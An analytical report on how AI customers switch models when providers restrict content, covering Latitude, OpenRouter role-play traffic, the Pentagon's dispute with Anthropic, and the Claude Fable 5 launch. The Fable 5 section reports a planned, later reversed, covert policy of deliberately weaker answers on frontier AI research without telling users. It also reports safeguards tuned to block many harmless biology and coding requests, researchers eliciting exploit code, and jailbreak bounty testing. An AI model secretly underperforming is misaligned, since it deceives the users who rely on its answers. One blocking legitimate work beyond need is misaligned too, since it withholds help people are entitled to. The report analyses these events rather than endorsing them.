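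Latitude also rebuilt Griffin, its smaller model, on GPT-J, the open-weight model NovelAI had used, according to an archived Latitude roadmap. Latitude's *AI Models and Change Log* lists the open-weight models MythoMax and Mixtral as entering regular service in January 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as an experimental option a month later. OpenAI was no longer Latitude's only supplier, but it could still sell Latitude a better model.

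A player could subscribe to NovelAI in minutes but had to accept a weaker model. Latitude had to test new models and adapt them to its game, but it could choose a large one. Its switch also changed the rules for players who had never considered leaving, because Latitude chose their supplier.

### Restrictions that remained after the moves

Latitude kept the rule that began the dispute even after it stopped depending on OpenAI. Its *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?*, dated 2024, still bans content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude says its controls stop the model from generating such material without punishing players or reading their private work. Latitude did escape the broader restriction on adult sex and violence, along with OpenAI's power to decide how to enforce the narrower ban.

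Latitude also remained bound by the law, although countries differ on whether their bans on sexual material involving children cover purely written fiction. Changing models would not exempt AI Dungeon's iPhone version from Apple's ban on pornographic apps. A service that runs in a web browser can avoid Apple's review, but it still needs a company to process its subscriptions, and that company can restrict content whichever model the service uses. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games after pressure from payment companies.

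The case is good evidence that lawful erotica and violent fantasy moved to other models, but it can't show how much of the content OpenAI most wanted to stop moved with them. Latitude kept the ban on that content, and NovelAI's encryption prevents outsiders from counting what its users write.

### Role-play traffic since 2025

The largest body of data on where role-play happens comes from OpenRouter, the gateway described earlier. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. The researchers could see which model handled each request but not the text. To identify the subject, they used labels that OpenRouter had produced by running a Google classifier on at most the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. Those prompts came from customers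 who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Consistent labels began only in May 2025.

Role-play, which in this study includes role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue, accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Programming came second, at 15–20%. Open-weight models also gained a larger share of role-play during 2025:

| Models used for role-play | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
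|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open-weight, from China | 8% | about 15% |

The final 15% is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. A chart caption in the study describes an even split between Chinese and other open-weight models, which doesn't match the figures in the text.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the popularity of open-weight models for role-play partly to lighter content filters. This is plausible, but their records don't include customers' reasons for choosing a model. Price is another possible cause, because role-play uses many tokens and its users pay relatively little for each. Nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labeled as role-playing games, and only 15.4% as adult. The adult share may be too low, since a story that turned sexual after its first 1,000 characters could be labeled as something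 else. Even so, much of the role-play traffic may have had little to do with sexual content, and proprietary models still handled two-fifths of role-play tokens.

In later figures from the same gateway, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* puts role-play at 9.7% of classified tokens between May 2025 and October 2026, and programming at 50.7%. The 9.7% covers all models, while the earlier 52% covered only open-weight ones, so the two figures don't show that role-play collapsed. The mix of traffic has also changed. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agents, programs that use models to carry out tasks in many steps, had generated only 8% of tokens a year earlier. With agents growing this fast, role-play's share could fall even if its use grew considerably.

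Role-players also seem to change models more slowly than programmers. A leading model's share of tokens took 29 weeks to halve in role-play and nine weeks in programming. The gap is partly because role-players keep adopting a model for most of its first year, which hides some of the later decline. Still, a strict provider that loses role-players may wait longer for them to try another model than it would for programmers.

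OpenRouter's traffic leaves out conversations in ChatGPT and other consumer apps, which probably makes open-weight models look more important for role-play than they are. It also leaves out people and companies, such as NovelAI, that run open-weight models on their own or rented machines, which makes these models look less important. It is not known which effect is larger.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that closed models from four leading laboratories fell from 64% to 23% of OpenRouter's tokens between January 2025 and July 2026. Their absolute use grew nearly fortyfold over the same period. Proprietary models' role-play traffic may likewise have grown while its share fell.

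### Did competition loosen the rules on adult content?

OpenAI relaxed its rules to some extent, as might be expected if losing this business put pressure on the large providers. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to permit erotica in limited contexts, including some creative ones. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then postponed this "adult mode" to early 2026 while it worked on estimating users' ages, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

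The timing of the announcement is consistent with competition having prompted it. Elon Musk's company xAI had released a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025, and proprietary models were losing share of role-play on OpenRouter. But Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect users with mental health problems, and that it now had better safeguards and wanted to treat adults as adults. His statement doesn't rule out competition as a motive, since a company might prefer such an explanation to admitting that it feared its rivals.

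OpenAI's later decision to shelve adult mode is harder to explain by competition alone, because permissive open-weight models were still available and the commercial reason for offering it remained. Adult mode was also meant for ChatGPT users, and would not by itself have changed the rules for an API customer like Latitude.

Anthropic's usage policy still banned sexually explicit content in 2025, and the ban probably cost it little of its existing business. More than 80% of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter went to programming and technology, and only a very small share went to role-play. The ban may have helped keep role-players away, but Anthropic was earning its money from customers who used Claude for other things.

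## The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic after a dispute over permitted uses

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, stopped using Anthropic's models because the company would not remove two restrictions from its terms. The Pentagon moved the work to other suppliers, including OpenAI and xAI, much as Latitude had moved its game away from OpenAI. Unlike Latitude, it could also penalize Anthropic and press its contractors to drop the company.

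### How the dispute developed

In June 2025, OpenAI won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). In July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement also worth up to $200 million, and Google and xAI received similar awards.

Anthropic's Claude had become the first leading AI model on classified government networks through partnerships with AWS and Palantir, Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. National security customers used a version called Claude Gov, whose usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions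 for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the department's staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

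Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By these accounts, the two sides disagreed less about how the Pentagon planned to use Claude than about whether a supplier could set limits stricter than the law.

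When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. One was xAI, which had just accepted the "all lawful" standard for using its Grok models on classified systems, according to press reports. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

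Anthropic refused on February 26, the same week it revised its general safety policy. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That same day, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply classified systems.

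Negotiations continued briefly. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### What the suppliers agreed to

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But it granted the "all lawful purposes" permission that Anthropic had refused.

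| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, February 2026 | OpenAI's changes, March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security uses, apart from the two exclusions | All lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and safety protocols | None |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with listed laws and orders | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with purchased personal data |
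| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control | None |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Not one of the two exclusions | No decisions for which the same rules require human approval | None |
| Means of enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own classifiers, cloud-only access and security-cleared staff | None |

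Little is publicly known about xAI's terms beyond its reported acceptance of the "all lawful" standard.

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to the government's existing rules, because it applies only where those rules already require human control. The Pentagon directive cited in the clause requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, along with testing and senior review, but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied even to an autonomous weapon that was lawful and had passed every review.

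OpenAI says the government couldn't loosen these limits by changing the law or its policies, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text is less clear. The sentence about testing cites the weapons directive by date, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date.

The surveillance clause changed after a public backlash. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the matter with Michael, and the two sides agreed on new language. They had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change on March 3.

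The new wording is much closer to what Anthropic wanted. It covers personal data that agencies buy from commercial sellers, which was an obvious way to watch Americans without breaking the law. But it prohibits only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it would not cover another of Amodei's worries, that a model might collect more than its user meant it to.

OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the models. The SA Observer reports that Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army who now leads a policy group, complained that OpenAI refused to publish this provision and said he doubted it existed. OpenAI has released only excerpts, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

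OpenAI has much stronger means of enforcement than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down after delivering Claude Gov to the department or a contractor. Software on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. The two exclusions relied on only one of the four layers of restriction described earlier, the contract.

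OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with classifiers that it can update, and says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's limits. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but it matters less for planning or choosing targets, which a model in a data centre can help with.

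### Whether the Pentagon escaped the restrictions

The Pentagon got the lawful-use term it had demanded, and Anthropic, which had refused it, lost the work. On weapons, the Pentagon's new contract with OpenAI adds no limits beyond the department's own rules. The Pentagon also has several suppliers, so if OpenAI's classifiers block a task, its staff may be able to use Grok instead. If xAI's terms are as loose as reports suggest, OpenAI's safeguards don't determine what the department as a whole can do, however strict they are.

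But the department also accepted limits resembling those it had rejected. Within days of banning Anthropic, it agreed to a surveillance clause that explicitly restricts a lawful practice, the purchase of personal data. It also accepted a supplier with more power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic ever had, because OpenAI controls its cloud service and classifiers and can stop a request in practice. Michael had justified Anthropic's designation partly by warning that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin wrote in the order that it was undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

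The department's objection makes more sense as one about authority. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a military customer it could sound like having to ask a company for permission in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

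On balance, the Pentagon's new contracts free it from Anthropic's restriction on weapons and restrict surveillance somewhat more narrowly than Anthropic did. There is no public evidence that the department has used any replacement model for mass surveillance or to let weapons kill without human control, so it is unknown whether the uses Anthropic excluded have moved to other models.

The company in the earlier example redirected only its refused requests, but the Pentagon moved its permitted work because of two prohibited uses that it said it had no plans for. Refusals played hardly any part in the move. Before the dispute, Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The government's lawyers did cite Claude's 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and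 Anthropic worked with the government to make it usable for the agency's purposes.

### What it cost to replace Claude

Some civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An agency can cut off access quickly if its staff can do without the tool or already have another.

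Classified work was harder to move. Anthropic had undergone 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance, and the department and its cloud providers tested each Claude model before deploying it. Contractors had also built Claude into their own products. A senior defence official had told the press in February that disentangling the military from Claude would be enormously painful. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude during strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order to stop using it.

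The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Claude, so the deadline was the start of September. In June the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael said in an interview that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, and that all the work on Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 20, more than a month late, and did not explain the delay, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

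The whole move therefore took between seven and eight months. That is much longer than it takes to change a line in a gateway's settings, but short for replacing part of a military computer system during a war. Few companies have to meet similar security requirements or have as many rival suppliers eager for the work. The financial cost is unclear because the department has not published what it spent on testing, retraining staff and rebuilding software.

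Evidence about quality is also limited. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations and written the memorandum that justified Anthropic's designation, so he had good reason to call the replacement a success. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of API access, agents and email integration, so the comparison reflects the government's software more than the models.

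Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because no company stays ahead for long. The department now wants several models, which should make its next change of supplier cheaper and weaken the bargaining position of any company that later asks to restrict how its model is used.

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports Lin cites, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, soon began deploying it. White House officials also discussed working with Anthropic on the model. Lin treated this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. It is also some evidence that quality keeps customers with a strict supplier, since these officials sought out Anthropic's technology weeks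 after the president told them to stop using it.

### The movement from ChatGPT to Claude

After OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, some consumers switched the other way, from ChatGPT to Claude. Claude rose to the top of the free-app chart in Apple's US store. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% on February 28 from the day before, while downloads of Claude's app rose 51%.

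These percentages don't show how many people left ChatGPT. It had far more users than Claude, so a surge of deletions could barely shrink it while giving Claude a big boost. The estimates also cover a single day, and people who delete an app can reinstall it the following week. The estimates are good evidence of a sudden reaction, but not of a lasting change in which product people used.

App-store figures are even weaker evidence about API customers. App users, like Arena's visitors, can switch in seconds, and a person who downloads Claude can keep using ChatGPT. The figures also count downloads, while API revenue depends on how much work customers send, so one large company may matter more than thousands of new app users.

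These consumers also had a different motive, since they were reacting to a company's conduct rather than to rules that had restricted their own work. At most, the episode suggests that some people prefer a supplier that refuses certain business. The government's lawyers later cited press reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown, but that growth could have come from many kinds of customer and for many reasons.

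### When the customer can punish the supplier

If the Pentagon had only cancelled its contracts, it would have been an ordinary change of supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company, and Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Lin's March 26 order, which temporarily blocked the government's measures, expressly allowed the department to stop using Claude.

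Hegseth's ban covering contractors went much further. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban, but before Lin blocked it, it led contractors to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with the company.

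Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made the estimate to support its lawsuit, so it had reason to stress the damage. But its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the pressure on other customers threatened far more of its revenue than the loss of the contract did.

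These customers left because they were afraid of losing government business. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's exclusions interfered with their work, so their departures shouldn't count as evidence that strict rules drive customers away. An ordinary API customer can't make other customers afraid of losing business in this way, so the case is better evidence about selling to governments than about the API market in general.

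Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the government had used two different laws against it, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts reached opposite results:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
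| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures, March 26 | Declined to suspend the designation, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The law at issue there concerns the risk of an adversary sabotaging a system or secretly adding unwanted functions. Lin held that the law did not cover a company that openly insisted on contract terms, especially one that could not access its models after delivering them.

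The appeals court deferred more to the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April the same court had weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation of the law, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

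The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore still stands under the 2018 law, and it applies to contractors' work on the department's systems as well as to direct purchases. It doesn't revive Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, but many contractors may leave Anthropic anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that uses one model for all its work might find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that Claude is never used on a military system.

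On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would let the government punish any company that fell out of favour. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A win for Anthropic would remove the legal barrier to its return, but the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

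## Claude Fable 5: stricter safeguards and a test of customer loyalty

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over two restrictions that had hardly ever interfered with its work. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, interfered with customers' work much more often, because Anthropic had deliberately set its safeguards to block more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. It was also the most capable model the company had offered to the general public, and customers who wanted to escape the safeguards had to give up the best model on the market. The launch therefore tested whether quality keeps customers with a strict provider. The result is hard to interpret because customers also faced a high price, a new data rule, a government ban and new models from competitors over the next seven weeks.

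### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of vetted organisations, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had new classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

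The biology classifier was the least selective. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the same question can come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In cybersecurity, the classifier blocked clearly harmful requests, such as writing a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also had it block a wide "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so that a trick that got slightly past the classifier would still not reach anything dangerous.

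In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests, and the apps notified the user. API customers got a substitute model only if they had chosen one, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of requests blocked was probably lower, because a long session may contain one blocked request among hundreds.

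A fallback to a good older model makes a refusal much less costly. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000,000 requests, an answer was worth $0.50 and a refusal was worth nothing. If 5% of requests instead fall back to the strict provider's older model, and its answers are worth $0.45, then a second provider whose answers are worth the full $0.50 would add 50,000 × $0.05, or $2,500. That is less than the $3,000 cost of adding it, so the company stays with one provider, even though its requests trigger safeguards five times as often as in the original example. A research biologist might reach a different result, since Opus 4.8's answers could be much worse than Fable's.

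Anthropic kept data from all Fable 5 customers for 30 days, whether they used the model directly or through other companies' clouds. It said it needed the data to detect attacks spread across many requests and would not train models on it. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted.

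The stricter safeguards inconvenienced customers but also gave them some security. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

### The hidden limits on AI research

The launch announcement left out a fourth safeguard. In the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models or designing AI chips. Users would not be told. Instead of sending these requests to another model, Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", or apply a small amount of extra training. The software developer Simon Willison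 (2026) quoted the passage on June 10.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. They would have to send about seven times the average for that share to fall to 4.4%, the level at which, in the earlier example, moving all work became better than staying. AI developers may well send that much, but the limit would still have seriously restricted some of them.

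Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In the system card, Anthropic says it added a technical barrier because Claude might speed up other developers whose safeguards are weaker, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The barrier also protected Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't easily separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

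If a provider secretly weakens an answer instead of refusing, a gateway won't redirect the request, because the answer looks ordinary. A hidden limit therefore keeps restricted work from moving to another model better than an open refusal does, at least until customers find out. Once they do, they have reason to doubt every answer on the subject, and the safest response is to move all their AI research elsewhere.

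Goldman (2026) collected the complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about researchers who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

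Anthropic backed down within about a day. On Wednesday, June 10, it told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company revised the system card on June 11.

In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard to learn how to get around it, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. It said an invisible safeguard can also target a narrower set of requests, with fewer false alarms. Anthropic then made the limits visible and warned customers to expect more mistaken refusals as a result. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should have dropped.

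The episode shows that customers can change a provider's rules by complaining, without leaving. None of the critics Goldman quotes said they had stopped using Claude. Other early users cared more about what the model could do. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that it outperformed "basically every other public model" he had used by a considerable margin. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the release exciting but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

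### The suspension and return

The US government decided that Fable 5's safeguards, which many users considered too strict, were too weak. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

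The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. In the company's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

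Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Many customers probably paid for Claude mainly to help them code, so the new safeguards were more likely to affect their everyday work.

According to Anthropic's notices, the government lifted its controls on June 30 and access to the model returned on July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout* agrees, but *Quantitative Analysis*, an online study of the suspension, gives July 3 as the return date. The July 1 date applies to Anthropic's platforms, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited somewhat longer. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's direct customers were without Fable 5 from the evening of June 12 until July 1.

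After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Others objected that subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on the model and would soon have to pay for it separately.

### OpenRouter traffic during the suspension

The suspension forced every Fable 5 user to choose another model at the same time. *Quantitative Analysis* used data from OpenRouter to calculate how each developer's share of prompt tokens changed:

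| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| All tokens on OpenRouter | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |

The study concludes that the Chinese company Z.ai took most of the 3.1 percentage points Anthropic lost after its launch week. Z.ai had released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The study dates the release to the day after the ban, but its daily figures show the announcement on June 16, four days after the ban.

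Those daily figures make the suspension look less important. GLM-5.1, Z.ai's previous model, had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. If Fable's users had rushed to GLM when they lost access, its traffic should have risen at once, but it fell to 42 billion on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. The surge began on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and by Wednesday the two GLM models together were handling 600 billion. The release of a cheap new model explains this timing better than the loss of Fable does, although some developers may have spent the weekend looking for a replacement.

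Z.ai's rise from zero is also exaggerated. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 would already have had nearly 2% of traffic in early June, so the table seems to count only GLM-5.2. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose from about 2% to about 7%. All the percentages are rough, since the eight developers in the full table account for 99.8% of traffic in the first week, which leaves only 0.2% for GLM-5.1 and all other developers.

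About half of Anthropic's 3.1-point loss reversed its gain in launch week. Its share in late June was 1.5 points lower than before Fable 5 launched, but Anthropic's traffic was about a fifth higher because OpenRouter had grown. DeepSeek, which no government had suspended, lost 6.8 points over the same four weeks.

The figures still show that developers who already use a gateway can adopt a new model very quickly, since a model that hardly anyone had used on June 16 had about one-fifteenth of OpenRouter's traffic within two weeks. But they don't measure how developers react to refusals. A suspension takes away all of a model's answers, while Fable's classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and an older Claude model handled many of those. Developers who moved during the suspension may never have triggered a classifier. The China analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in the study, expected "partial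 routing, not overnight replacement".

### Reports of a move to Codex

There are also signs of switching in coding tools. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reportedly charted a fall in Claude's share from 95% to 73%. These figures must describe a group that had been using almost nothing but Claude, perhaps a single company or a circle of devoted programmers, because Anthropic's share of the whole market was much smaller. It had about 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, and about 19% of OpenRouter's tokens just before Fable's launch. The fall would mean that the group had started using a second supplier seriously but still did nearly three-quarters of its work with Claude.

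OpenAI also reported heavy use of Codex, its rival to Anthropic's Claude Code. On July 12 Willison quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux calling the previous 48 hours of Codex use "intense". OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 and was loosening its usage limits, while Anthropic was still rationing Fable 5 to subscribers. Programmers had good reasons to try Codex that week even if Claude had never refused them anything, and many could have kept using Claude as well.

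Reporting suggests that few businesses abandoned Claude for coding. In *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, Bratton found that Claude Code's dominance was "proving hard to shake" despite competition and customers' doubts about the cost of AI tools.

### What businesses bought in July

Spending records cover a broader group of customers than OpenRouter does. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks which AI products its customers pay for. July was the first month in which businesses could use Fable 5 almost without interruption. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic that month, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. OpenAI's share rose by only 0.23 points, to 39.7%.

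But few of Anthropic's customers made much use of its best model. Businesses bought 6% of their Anthropic tokens from Fable 5 and spent 11.4% of their Anthropic budget on it, so they paid about twice as much per token for Fable as for Anthropic's other models. OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models. The sample leans towards technology companies, so Kharazian thinks Fable's true share was probably even lower.

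In a second Ramp breakdown, which Willison reproduced in August, Fable accounts for 8.0% of July spending on Anthropic and Opus 4.8 for 28.0%. The ten listed models account for only 63% in total, perhaps because Ramp couldn't match the rest to a model. Fable's share of spending on the listed models alone is 12.7%, close to the other estimate.

On these figures, businesses stayed with Anthropic but mostly did not use the model with the strictest safeguards. Opus 4.8 was cheaper than Fable 5, had looser restrictions and did not require customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A company that found Fable too restrictive could go back to Opus by changing the model's name in its software, without a new contract or legal review. It would still appear as an Anthropic customer in Ramp's figures on businesses, while the move away from Fable would appear in Ramp's figures on models.

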